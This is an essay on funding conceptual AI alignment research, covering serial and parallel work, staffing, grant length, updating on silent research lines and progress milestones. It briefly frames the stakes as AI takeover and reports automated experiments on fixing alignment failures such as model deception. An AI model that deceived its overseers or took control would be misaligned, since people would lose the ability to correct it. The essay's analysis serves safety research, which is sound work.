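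Christiano's position is between these. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. A commenter objected that methods which don't align today's models can hardly scale to superintelligence. Christiano replied that developers have not pushed existing methods close to their limits, but agreed that developers might still use them too badly to prevent a takeover. Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, though he could still give all of them together a higher chance.

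Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding, with a little effort reserved for fundamentally new methods. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. That is a reasonable case for funding conceptual research, even if a breakthrough will probably be unnecessary. A new theory would be most valuable if existing methods failed, and by then there might be only months or a few years left to develop one.

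## Staffing, or how many researchers and how they should divide the work

If existing alignment methods failed and developers needed a new theory within a few years, companies and governments would probably offer plenty of money to develop one. Whether that money could produce a theory in time depends on how much of the research is parallel, meaning many people can do it at once, and how much is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before it.

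### Soares's model of serial time

Nate Soares illustrated the difference with a deliberately simple model in which aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do side by side. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years of consecutive work. Researchers can work on all four at once, but nobody can finish any of them sooner.

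Forty people could do everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Adding another thousand people would not make it any faster. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. Soares was arguing against researchers who speed up AI development and justify it by the benefits for alignment. In his model, a project that completed all 900 parallel person-years but brought dangerous AI two years closer would be fatal, because dangerous AI would arrive in 24 years, before the long pieces were finished.

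The result is so stark partly because every long piece is assumed to take exactly 25 years. If their lengths instead vary independently around 25 years, on a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, the chance of finishing all four is about 11% within 26 years and 3% within 24. Losing two years still removes nearly three quarters of the chance, but the chance was already small.

Soares thinks that researchers can mostly observe how AI systems behave in parallel, but that finding the right concepts is mostly serial work. In his reading of history, a new generation often has to grow up with a flawed framework before anyone can see how to replace it. His examples of work that needed years of concentrated thought are general relativity and Grothendieck's algebraic geometry. Both support the need for serial work, but they are weaker evidence that it takes a generation. Einstein took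 eight years to get from his 1907 principle to the final equations, and Grothendieck's group had the main results of étale cohomology about seven years after he began rebuilding the subject.

### Whether researchers "stack"

Soares also argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in about a quarter of the time. Each strong newcomer tends to start a new direction. For example, he doesn't think Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth and Kosoy speed up one another's work. Collaborators and support staff might make the leader of one direction twice as fast. Soares tried several ways to get more than one leader to pursue the same direction, but they failed. If every direction took exactly 30 years to succeed, adding leaders who each started a new one would not bring a solution any sooner.

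But different directions would probably take different amounts of time. If each had a constant yearly chance of success and an average wait of 30 years, the first of ten independent directions would succeed after three years on average. A more plausible model has a minimum of ten years for any direction, followed by a random wait that averages another 20. The first success then takes an average of 30 years with one direction, 12 with ten and 10.2 with a hundred, so the first few extra leaders shorten the wait far more than later ones do.

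Research on AI safety via debate is a partial counterexample to Soares's claim, since several groups improved on one another's protocols. They could do this because they shared a precise question, which most of the people Soares named did not.

The field may also have been too small for good partnerships to form. In a discussion of Soares's argument, a former academic guessed that only one in 200 to 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would share an approach and get on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one good match is between 4% and 20%. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, which should include about five to 25 good matches. If the guess is roughly right, Soares's failed attempts are weak evidence of what a larger field could do.

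### Telling serial work from parallel work

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that slower economic growth might give research on "friendly" AI (FAI) more time to catch up with other AI research, because he thought safety research depended more on insights that build on one another. Christiano replied that this serial depth was less than 50% likely to be the main extra difficulty of safety work. Yudkowsky conceded that this was the weak point of his case, but still put the odds in his favour at between two and four to one. Neither had data, and their estimates are not very far apart.

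A planner usually can't tell which steps are serial until somebody has solved the problem. For example, getting past the exponent of 1/2 looked like a necessary step towards bounded gaps between primes until Maynard managed without it. If a funder had assigned every specialist to that step, nobody would have been looking for a way around it. Researchers can test several approaches in parallel, even if each one turns out to be a long series of dependent steps.

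Some proposals aim to speed up theoretical work by dividing it differently. Assistants could take over a researcher's chores, and specialists could be on call to teach unfamiliar mathematics, as Grossmann did for Einstein. Both would shorten steps that have to be done in sequence. A more expensive proposal is to fund a hundred or more small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and to expect about one in a hundred to succeed. This would allow many more attempts, though each would take as long as before.

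### Many lines of research at once

The case for many attempts is simple arithmetic. If each line of research has a 2% chance of success and the lines are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

The portfolio's chance of success depends heavily on whether the lines are independent. Suppose all 50 depend on one assumption, such as that theorems about ideal agents will apply to trained neural networks. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being true and each line still has a 2% chance of success overall, each has a 20% chance when the assumption is true. The portfolio then has only a 10% chance of any success, because all the lines fail together if the assumption is false.

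| How the 50 lines are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent | 64% |
| One shared assumption, 50% likely to be true | 44% |
| Five groups of ten, each with its own assumption, 10% likely to be true | 37% |
| One shared assumption, 10% likely to be true | 10% |
| All succeed or fail together | 2% |

If all 50 lines of research share one assumption that is 10% likely to be true, the first ten give a 9% chance of success, and the other 40 together add only one percentage point. One line that doesn't depend on the assumption, with the same 2% chance of success, would add nearly two points. A funder in that position should look for people who reject the assumption, even if they seem slightly less promising.

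Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give similar advice about safety techniques that developers would use together. When ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated. They compared seven techniques and tentatively concluded that many could fail under the same conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities. Their analysis was theoretical, and they did not measure any correlations.

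Lines of conceptual alignment research probably overlap too. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism both concern idealised reasoners, while natural abstractions and ARC's estimates both depend on finding usable structure inside trained networks. Even if the five lines that have produced theorems were independent, a 2% chance for each would give only about a 10% chance overall. Finding 50 independent lines would probably be harder than funding them.

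Suppose 200 researchers could form either 50 groups of four, each with a 2% chance of success, or ten groups of 20. If chances rise in proportion to group size, each larger group has a 10% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, about the same as with the 50 small groups. If chances rise only with the square root of group size because people duplicate work, each larger group has a 4.5% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 37%. Small groups therefore do at least about as well as large ones, unless a line of research needs a minimum number of people, such as ten, in which case groups of four would achieve nothing.

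### Evidence on small and large teams

For several years, the best-known evidence about team size also seemed to favour small groups. Wu, Wang and Evans studied more than 50 million teams and concluded that small teams tend to introduce new ideas and large teams tend to develop existing ones. They recommended supporting both. Their study appeared in *Nature* in 2019, after a preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017).

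They measured this with the disruption index:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references. *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. If *F* is 60, *B* is 40 and *R* is 100, the index is 0.1. A high index suggests that the paper has replaced the work it was based on.

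Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the apparent advantage of small teams comes mostly from their shorter reference lists. Large teams cite more works, which makes it more likely that a later paper that cites the team's work will also cite something on the list and so move from *F* to *B*. A longer list also increases *R*. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of all sizes had similar lists, the trend reversed and larger teams became more disruptive. The trend also reversed when they scored each paper against one reference at a time and averaged the results. They also found that Nobel-winning papers averaged 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for similar papers.

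Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), objecting that the new measure wrongly classifies development as disruption. For example, a 1995 paper extended an earlier team's creation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of very cold matter, from rubidium to sodium. It scores −0.55 on the old index but +0.61 on the new one, because it displaced many little-cited references while building on the one that mattered most. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

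That is a strong objection to the new measure, but it doesn't restore the original conclusion. Lin and colleagues show that, among papers with equally long reference lists, multi-author papers are more likely than single-author papers to be strongly developmental. Large teams could produce more strongly developmental work and also more highly disruptive work.

The choice of citation window doesn't seem to explain Huang and Xie's reversal, which appeared at every window they tried, from two years to no limit. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) did find, in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, that small teams can need a decade or more before their disruptive work shows up in citations, so a five-year window makes large teams look better than they are.

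A funder should not use this evidence to choose between groups of four and groups of 20. All of these studies compare papers that teams chose to write, and a hard experiment may need a large team no matter who leads it. The studies also provide little evidence about theory.

### What AI researchers change

AI agents can add parallel effort cheaply. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means the student reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of research time and about $18,000. But the results disappeared in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

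A broader test followed in August. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude found fixes for all ten of the failures it worked on, including deception, and outscored 28 human safety researchers who had up to eight hours. The fixes also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The accompanying paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), explains that the experiment used benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, to decide whether a fix worked.

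This is what Carlsmith calls empirical alignment research, and in 2026 AI agents can clearly do some of it well. He worries more about automating conceptual research, which is harder to check because human experts still disagree about which existing work is good. Bowkis and colleagues add that even empirical results require difficult judgement, since researchers have to infer from imperfect tests how a deployed model would behave.

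AI can also shorten serial steps. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that when each person gets more done, one person can complete a sequence of steps that would once have taken several careers. If AI did 80% of the work in one of Soares's 25-year pieces ten times faster, and people did the other 20% at their usual speed, the piece would take seven years. Even if the AI's share took no time, the human share would still take five years, which is longer than some researchers expect to have before superintelligence.

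Much of that human share would be judging ideas, and producing more ideas makes judging harder. Suppose AI agents write 1,000 conceptual proposals, of which ten are good, and expert judges correctly classify 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. The judges would accept nine good proposals and 99 bad ones, so only about 8% of the accepted proposals would be good. If each proposal takes four hours to read, one round of judging would occupy 25 full-time experts for a month.

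AI models may be able to take over some of the judging. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) tests how well models reason about questions that experiments and proofs can't settle. The largest part of the index compares models' ratings of 1,461 arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk with human experts' ratings. In August the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index. Random guessing would score 0, and the best achievable score is probably about 91 because human ratings are inconsistent. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

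This is good evidence that AI can help sort arguments, but one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments. Experts who rated the same arguments mostly agreed, though a model that matched their ratings could also miss what they miss. Rating an objection to an existing position is also easier than recognising that a whole field has chosen the wrong definitions.

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first, then using it to improve how people judge conceptual work. For example, AI agents could run thousands of experiments on whether debate helps judges, or on whether a model that is honest where people can check it stays honest where they can't. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. He expects the full path to safe superintelligence to need more conceptual work,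 but such AI researchers could do much of it. If he is right, people working on evaluation may speed up conceptual research more than the same number of extra theorists would.

### Staffing for each pattern of progress

| If progress comes from | Staffing it favours |
|---|---|
| One breakthrough at a constant rate | As many independent researchers as the budget allows, with different assumptions |
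| Steps in sequence | A small, stable team for each chain, with successors who join before anyone leaves |
| A problem of unknown difficulty | Large increases on problems with little past work, since a few extra people barely change the total on an old one |
| Separate prerequisites | Specialists in several fields, and a few people who look for ways to combine their results |

Nobody knows which row describes conceptual alignment research, and different questions may belong in different rows. Small groups with different assumptions are a sensible start. They suit independent breakthroughs and separate prerequisites, and a group that stays together can also work through a chain of dependent steps. The Newton hypothesis, that important work builds mainly on earlier work by a few people, would justify choosing each group's leader more carefully, but it would not justify assigning every group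 to the same idea.

Large teams make more sense once a group has stated its question precisely. Polymath8 made fast progress on prime gaps because Zhang had already supplied a method that many people could improve at once. ARC's estimation problems and the theory of debate may be ready for larger teams, and AI agents could do much of the extra work because mathematicians and computers can check the results. For questions that are still vague, such as what makes a system an agent, a funder would do better to pay for a few more independent groups and for experienced outsiders to judge their work.

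## Patience, or how long to fund work without results

A funder who backs several small groups on vague questions should expect most of them to go years without a solution. Some of their lines of research will be sound but slow, and others could never have worked. The more often sound research would also have produced nothing in that time, the less the funder's confidence should fall.

### Updating on silence

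Suppose a line of research has a 50% chance of being sound, and a sound line takes ten years on average to produce a solution. If one breakthrough is enough, and the chance of finding it is the same every year, 61% of sound lines will still be silent after five years. Unsound lines are always silent. The chance that a silent line is sound is therefore

(0.5 × 0.61) / (0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 1) = 38%

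After 20 years only 14% of sound lines are still silent, and the chance falls to 12%.

Now suppose the solution takes four steps, one after another, averaging two and a half years each, and the funder can't see which of them researchers have finished. Five years is rarely enough for all four, so 86% of sound lines still have no results by then, and the funder's confidence falls only to 46%. But a quick step often makes up for a slow one, so the total seldom runs far beyond ten years. After 20 years, only about 4% of sound lines still have no results, so a lack of results is much stronger evidence against a line than it was at five years, and confidence falls to 4%.

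A funder deciding on a renewal also needs to know how likely the next grant is to bring the solution:

| Silent years so far | One breakthrough: line is sound | One breakthrough: solved in next five years | Four hidden steps: line is sound | Four hidden steps: solved in next five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 7% |
| 5 | 38% | 15% | 46% | 23% |
| 10 | 27% | 11% | 30% | 20% |
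| 15 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 12% | 5% | 4% | 3% |

When a solution takes four hidden steps, the chance of reaching it in the next five years triples during the first five years without results, even though the funder becomes slightly less confident in the line of research. Ending every grant that shows no results after five years would stop the work just before its most promising period.

The starting estimate matters too. If one breakthrough is enough, someone who was 90% sure at the outset would still be 55% sure after 20 years without results, so people who started with different estimates can reasonably disagree about the same failure.

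The ten-year average is also a guess. If the average for a sound line is equally likely to be ten years or 50, then after 20 years without results, the chance that the line is sound is 29% instead of 12%. But the chance of a solution in the next five years is only about 4%. Uncertainty about a problem's difficulty is therefore a reason for a funder to be more hopeful that the line is sound, but not to expect results soon.

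### When to drop an approach and when to return to it

A researcher whose approach fails can't tell whether the idea was bad or the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, worked out the best response in a model where a researcher can pay a fixed cost at any time to come up with a new approach. The researcher doesn't know whether each approach is valid or flawed. A flawed approach never produces a solution, while a valid one does so at a constant rate, which is higher if the problem is easy.

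If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to give each approach a fixed amount of effort, drop it for good and start another. That amount is larger when new approaches cost more, and smaller when valid approaches work quickly. If the difficulty is unknown, the best policy includes going back:

1. Work on one approach up to a certain amount of effort.
2. Start a second and give it the same amount.
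3. If that fails too, divide effort equally between the two for a while.
4. Start a third, let it catch up, then work on all three, and so on. Each approach gets more effort than before ahead of every new start.

The researcher returns to the first idea because the second failure is evidence that the problem is hard. Even a valid approach takes a long time on a hard problem, so the first failure now counts less against that idea.

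In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid. If the example's unit of time is ten years, a valid approach takes an average of five years on an easy problem and ten on a hard one. The researcher leaves the first approach after 10.6 years, spends as long on the second, and then divides 1.3 years between the two before starting a third. Confidence that the first approach is valid has dropped to 41% when the researcher leaves it, but rises to 43% during the unsuccessful work on the second. The first approach still isn't likely to succeed sooner, because the problem also looks harder. Returning to it makes sense mainly because a third approach now looks less attractive and would still cost as much to start.

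Two of the best-known solutions came from going back in this way. In 1915 Einstein returned to equations he had discarded, and in 1994 Wiles returned to a method he had dropped. Both still had their old work. Wu's researcher can resume an approach without penalty, but a group whose grant has ended may have scattered and forgotten much of what it knew. A funder who closes a line of research should therefore pay for a clear record of what people tried and where it failed.

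Other parts of the model apply less well to funders. As long as even a hard problem is solvable, Wu's researcher never stops trying new approaches, partly because working on an approach costs nothing once it exists. A funder has to pay salaries every year and needs a stopping point.

Wu also considered an investor who can reward success but can't observe how the researcher pursues it. The researcher does all the work of thinking up new approaches but receives only part of the reward, so they stay with each approach too long. Conceptual alignment researchers may have a similar incentive, since anyone who abandons a framework after years of work has to learn a new subject. Grants that explicitly cover a year of learning might reduce the problem.

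### Evidence on long grants

The best-known evidence for patient funding comes from biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, with scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI funded its scientists for several years and let them pursue whatever they liked, and its first review was lenient. NIH usually paid for specific projects and was less forgiving of failure. The sample included 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers, weighted to make the two groups more alike.

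After their appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper. One would expect more hits and more flops if the funding had led the scientists to take bigger risks.

The main weakness is that HHMI chose its scientists for their promise rather than at random. Nintil points out that they already had 2.3 times as many top papers per person as the comparison group before HHMI appointed them. A statistical method less prone to bias from existing trends lowers the estimate from 96% to 43%. The comparison group's output of top papers also fell afterwards, perhaps because some members had won their prizes after a lucky start and then returned to their normal level.

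Even if the funding did cause the difference, the length of the grants may not explain it. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) notes that HHMI also didn't require preliminary results or expect early ones. The NIH's Pioneer Award offers comparable freedom for only five years, whereas HHMI scientists can usually expect more than a decade of support. According to Nintil, experts who evaluated 35 Pioneers rated their best work only slightly below that of HHMI scientists. The extra years may therefore add little, though the NIH had also selected its Pioneers carefully. The same money would have bought about twice as many papers through ordinary NIH grants.

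To separate the effect of a grant's length from the effect of who receives it, Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors at major US research universities how they would change their work if given a hypothetical grant, whose size and length varied at random. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Even then, the effects were small. Making a grant 15–30% longer or larger changed the share of professors who chose a given strategy by one or two percentage points. On average, professors would have given up only about $50,000 for an extra year.

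People may not behave as they predict in a survey, but the result suggests that a long grant is a poor substitute for a secure job. This matters for conceptual alignment research because much of it takes place at small nonprofits, which usually can't offer tenure. Having to renew a grant can also discourage risk. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study in which NIH grants whose early results showed more risk-taking were 4% to 9.5% less likely to be renewed.

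Long grants could still matter by changing who applies. A model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues favours starting many projects and stopping most of them early. Nintil objects that the model assumes a fixed supply of projects, whereas researchers choose what to propose partly by how long they expect the money to last. Researchers with ideas that need ten years may never apply to a funder they expect to stop early.

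The evidence therefore supports giving good researchers security and freedom more than it supports any particular grant length. None of this evidence comes from pure theory, where a researcher may need little beyond a salary. Among unsuccessful applicants for a Pioneer Award, 80% pursued at least part of their idea anyway, and theorists might find it even easier to do so.

### Wiles, Einstein and the people nobody remembers

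People who argue for patience often cite Wiles's seven secret years on Fermat's Last Theorem or Einstein's eight on general relativity. These examples are subject to survivorship bias because they leave out the attempts that failed.

Einstein's later career is a counterexample. He spent his last 30 years trying to combine gravity and electromagnetism in a single theory, a search that APS News' *Einstein's quest for a unified theory* (2005) calls fruitless. In *Einstein's quest for unification*, Ellis (2005) quotes the biographer Abraham Pais, who judged that the work "led to no results of physical interest" and that the time for unification had not come. Ellis views the work more generously because Einstein made unification a goal that later physicists took up.

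Einstein was as persistent in these years as he had been before 1915. But physicists still lacked a good theory of the weak and strong forces, which a complete unification would have to include. One person's patience can't solve a problem that depends on ideas other people have yet to find.

The success stories are weak evidence for unlimited patience. Suppose again that a funder starts with even odds that a line of work will succeed, and that success takes ten years on average. After seven years without visible results, the funder's confidence would fall to 33% if the work needed one breakthrough, or 41% if it needed four hidden steps. After thirty years, it would be 5% with one breakthrough and 0.2% with four steps. A funder could therefore have supported Wiles throughout and still have stopped paying for Einstein's unified theory well before the end. In practice, neither man depended on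 such a decision, since Wiles was a professor at Princeton and Einstein had a secure post in Berlin by 1915.

Einstein's failure is well known only because he was already famous. Someone who works on a theorem in secret for seven years and finds nothing usually leaves no record, and few organisations announce, as MIRI did in 2020, that their research has largely failed. To learn how often persistence produces results, a funder would need to know how many equally able people worked as long on equally hard problems without success, and nobody has that number.

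### What a deadline changes

So far a late solution has been worth as much as an early one. In alignment, a theory that arrives after developers have built superintelligence may be useless. With the same starting assumptions, the chance of a solution in time depends on when that happens:

| Years until the deadline | One breakthrough | Four hidden steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 7% |
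| 10 | 32% | 28% |
| 20 | 43% | 48% |

A funder who is sure of a three-year deadline should strongly prefer problems that might yield to one insight. If the deadline is 20 years, the funder should slightly prefer problems that need steady accumulation.

Few forecasters are that sure. Irving's estimates, for example, range from two years to 20. If a funder gives even odds to three years and to 20, a line of work with four hidden steps has a 25% chance of succeeding in time, nearly all of it from the 20-year scenario. If the funder puts 90% on three years, the chance falls to 6%. The same change in forecast lowers the chance for a single breakthrough only from 28% to 16%. Forecasts therefore matter most for the longest projects, so a funder should reconsider those first when forecasts change.

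Faster research would have the same effect as a later deadline. If AI tripled the speed of every step, researchers could do nine years' work in three, and the chance of finishing four steps in that time would rise from 1.7% to 24%. That is a good reason to keep funding some long projects now, especially where the problem is precise enough for AI to do much of the work without waiting for human judgement.

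Long projects also make sense under a short deadline if their intermediate results are useful on their own. For example, a debate protocol that works only for some questions could still help people supervise AI. The case for funding is weakest when a project has to finish a series of slow conceptual steps before any of them is useful. Such a project deserves money mainly in proportion to the chance that AI takes a decade or more, or that governments slow it down.

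A deadline also affects how researchers should divide their time. In Wu's model, a constant yearly risk that the problem becomes irrelevant acts like greater impatience. When the difficulty is known, a little more impatience can lead a very patient researcher to try new approaches sooner. Much more impatience has the opposite effect, because it makes putting off the effort of a new approach more attractive. Myers and Tham found that longer grants make researchers care less about speed, which is another drawback when time is short. One compromise is to guarantee researchers' salaries for several years but review their choice of problem every year, so that they can change direction without losing their jobs.

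## Milestones, or what to measure before a solution arrives

A funder who reviews a group's choice of problem every year needs something to judge before there is a solution. If the solution depends on a single breakthrough, nothing useful can be measured before it comes, and any milestone the funder invents will only measure activity. If it takes several steps, each completed step is evidence of progress, but researchers may not know which results were steps until they see the solution. Taniyama's suggestion of 1955 turned out to be a step towards the general proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although nobody had yet connected it to the theorem, whereas proofs for exponents up to four million turned out not to be.

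Researchers also tend to know more about their own progress than the funder does, and they want the grant to continue.

### When researchers can misreport their progress

*Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) works out what a funder should do when progress reports may be false. It cites a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had come across false reports.

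In the model, a project needs two breakthroughs in sequence. The funder pays a steady cost and can see only the second breakthrough, which completes the project. The researchers know when they have made the first but can't prove it. While they work honestly, their chance of making each breakthrough stays constant over time. They can also secretly spend the money on something they prefer, in which case no breakthrough comes.

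A single fixed deadline works badly. Suppose a solution needs two breakthroughs, and each takes a year of honest work on average. With three months left, a group that still needs both has a 2.6% chance of finishing in time. With one month left, the chance is 0.3%. Such a group will give up at some point and spend the rest of the money on other things. If the funder cut off any group that admitted it had no first breakthrough, every group would claim to have one.

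The best contract has three parts, besides a payment on completion:

1. The funder guarantees money up to a "soft" deadline and needs no progress reports before then.
2. At the soft deadline, the funder asks whether the first breakthrough has happened. A group that says yes gets a short, fixed period to make the second.
3. A group that says no goes on probation, during which the funder may end the project at any moment, with a constant chance. If the group reports the breakthrough while on probation, it gets the same short period to finish.

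The length *s* of the short period depends on the rate of breakthroughs λ, the value of success *V* and the yearly cost *c*:

(λs + 2) × e^(−λs) = (λV − 2c) / (λV − c)

If each breakthrough takes a year on average and success is worth ten years' funding, *s* is about 1.3 years. If the researchers also value diverted money at half its worth, the soft deadline comes after about 2.9 years, and about 93% of projects succeed. Probation would last 1.3 years on average for a group that never made the first breakthrough, and lying would get it the same 1.3 years, so it gains nothing by lying. A group that has made the breakthrough prefers a guaranteed period to the risk of sudden termination.

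Green and Taylor knew of no funder that openly ends grants at random, but they noted that the US National Institutes of Health and other agencies are vague about what happens when reports are late. They also found that a little paperwork can help, because it makes a false claim less attractive to a group with no breakthrough, and a group that finishes before the soft deadline never has to do it.

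The model assumes everyone knows from the start that the project can succeed, so a lack of progress is never a sign that the idea is unsound. This fits alignment theory poorly, because whether an idea is sound is usually the main thing a funder of conceptual research needs to find out. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* comes closer, because it treats a milestone such as a prototype as a cheap way to learn about a project's quality before paying for the rest.

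The model also assumes that researchers recognise their own first breakthrough. Wiles could not tell for most of a year whether his proof was nearly finished. Green and Taylor found that if neither side can see the first breakthrough, the best contract is a plain deadline, and the funder does worse than when researchers can recognise the breakthrough and report it. A later model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues adds setbacks, such as the gap in Wiles's proof. After a late setback, the funder chooses at random between cancelling the project and extending it, so a project can run far over schedule and still be cancelled.

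### The record of six kinds of milestone

A milestone is evidence only if sound lines of research reach it more often than unsound ones. If 90% of sound lines and 80% of unsound ones produce a published paper within two years, a paper raises a funder's confidence that a line is sound only from 50% to 53%. Nobody has measured such rates for theoretical research, but the histories of solved and unsolved problems give some idea of which milestones are worth asking for.

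| Milestone | Led towards a solution | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Improved numerical record | Prime gaps below any fraction of the average, 2005 | Exponents for matrix multiplication, 2010 to early October 2026 |
| Special case | Hamilton's theorem on positively curved spaces, 1982 | The Poincaré conjecture in four or more dimensions |
| Precise statement of what is missing | Ribet's theorem linking Fermat to modularity, 1986 | Grothendieck's standard conjectures |
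| Barrier result | Relativization, which told circuit theorists what to avoid | All three barriers, as regards P versus NP itself |
| Tool that others use | Étale cohomology, and Cook and Mertz's method for saving memory | Strassen's laser method, after 1990 |
| Independent groups with the same definition | The symmetry behind the unified theory of the weak force and electromagnetism | Conservation of energy, where the definitions turned out to differ |

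Numerical records have been the least reliable milestones. Neither of the long-running measures for the Riemann hypothesis gave any sign of a proof until 2026. Most of the useful records came from a new method. For instance, OpenAI lowered the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.25 seven weeks before the proof that nothing lower is possible. A funder should therefore ask how a group set its record before asking how large the improvement was.

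Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar problem in AI safety. The company's interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. The team judged them by how closely they reproduced the original activity for a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned more from practical tests, such as whether classifiers built on these features handled unfamiliar data better. The classifiers mostly did not, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere.

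The method used to solve special cases matters more than the number of cases solved. Hamilton's Ricci flow later worked for the whole Poincaré conjecture, but the methods Smale and Freedman used in higher dimensions did not work in three.

A precise statement of what was missing preceded all four of the famous theorems, but it was a poor guide to when the proof would come. The solution came eight years after Ribet's theorem in one case and eight years after Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım's reduction in another, but 24 years after Weil stated his conjectures and about 23 after Thurston stated his. The piece identified as missing can also turn out to be unnecessary. Deligne never needed the standard conjectures, and Maynard never needed the exponent above 1/2. A precisely stated problem can also stay open much longer, as the Riemann hypothesis has for 167 years.

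Among milestones, tools that other people use probably have the best record, though that use can take years or decades to appear. Physicists hardly cited Weinberg's 1967 paper for four years, and Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm became part of the fast method for 3SUM only after 44 years. A funder therefore learns almost nothing if nobody has used a group's tool after two years.

Barrier results are worth funding, but they don't indicate that a solution is close. Independent agreement is most useful for judging definitions, but people who have read the same papers may agree for that reason alone.

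### What funders and research groups ask for

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has been one of the largest recent funders of this kind of work. According to the fund's web page, *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. As of 2026, the fund is closed to applications, and the institute thinks a similar programme is unlikely this year.

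*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, which the institute issued in 2025, asked applicants in that round to describe their expected results and timeline in no more than 500 words. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve the proposal with an expert sponsor and agreed with the institute how often to report. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, if the group submits reports based on its milestones. At the end, it checks whether the project has achieved every agreed outcome.

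The assessors wanted work that went beyond incremental improvements, but they also wanted clearly defined outcomes. Both demands are reasonable, but they conflict in theoretical research, because a group that can list its results two years ahead probably knows most of the steps already. Monthly payment against milestones also differs sharply from Green and Taylor's contract, in which researchers report nothing before the soft deadline. But the institute, unlike the funder in their model, has experts who can check progress themselves.

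Before 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough. It now requires them to match random sampling. A method that can't do this isn't worth using, so the benchmark has a meaningful threshold, unlike the error of a sparse autoencoder.

ARC can also apply the test to a series of harder and harder cases. By late 2025 it had solved a geometric problem about randomly placed planes and made substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In 2026 it solved the case of wide networks with random weights. The case of random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, was still open in 2025, and ARC thought solving it might be major progress towards the general case. An outsider can follow this series without judging the philosophy behind it.

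Progress on other parts of the agenda is much harder to track. To handle trained networks, ARC must identify the structure that training creates and feed it into the estimate. In a 2026 post, a researcher at ARC admitted that nobody there fully understood even one non-trivial example of this. The post says that good examples on simple models would be "a huge win" and continued failure "a huge red flag". That is nearly a condition for stopping, but it has no deadline. Christiano comes closer to setting one in *Returning to ARC*, where he says he thinks that if the agenda fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to 12 months.

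ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have also launched a public contest to improve ARC's algorithms for networks with random weights. The contest will probably produce many new records, but most will matter little to a funder unless they come from methods that might extend to trained networks.

### Wentworth's charge

In December 2024 John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers work on problems because they are tractable, whether or not the answers matter. He compared these researchers to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because the light is better there.

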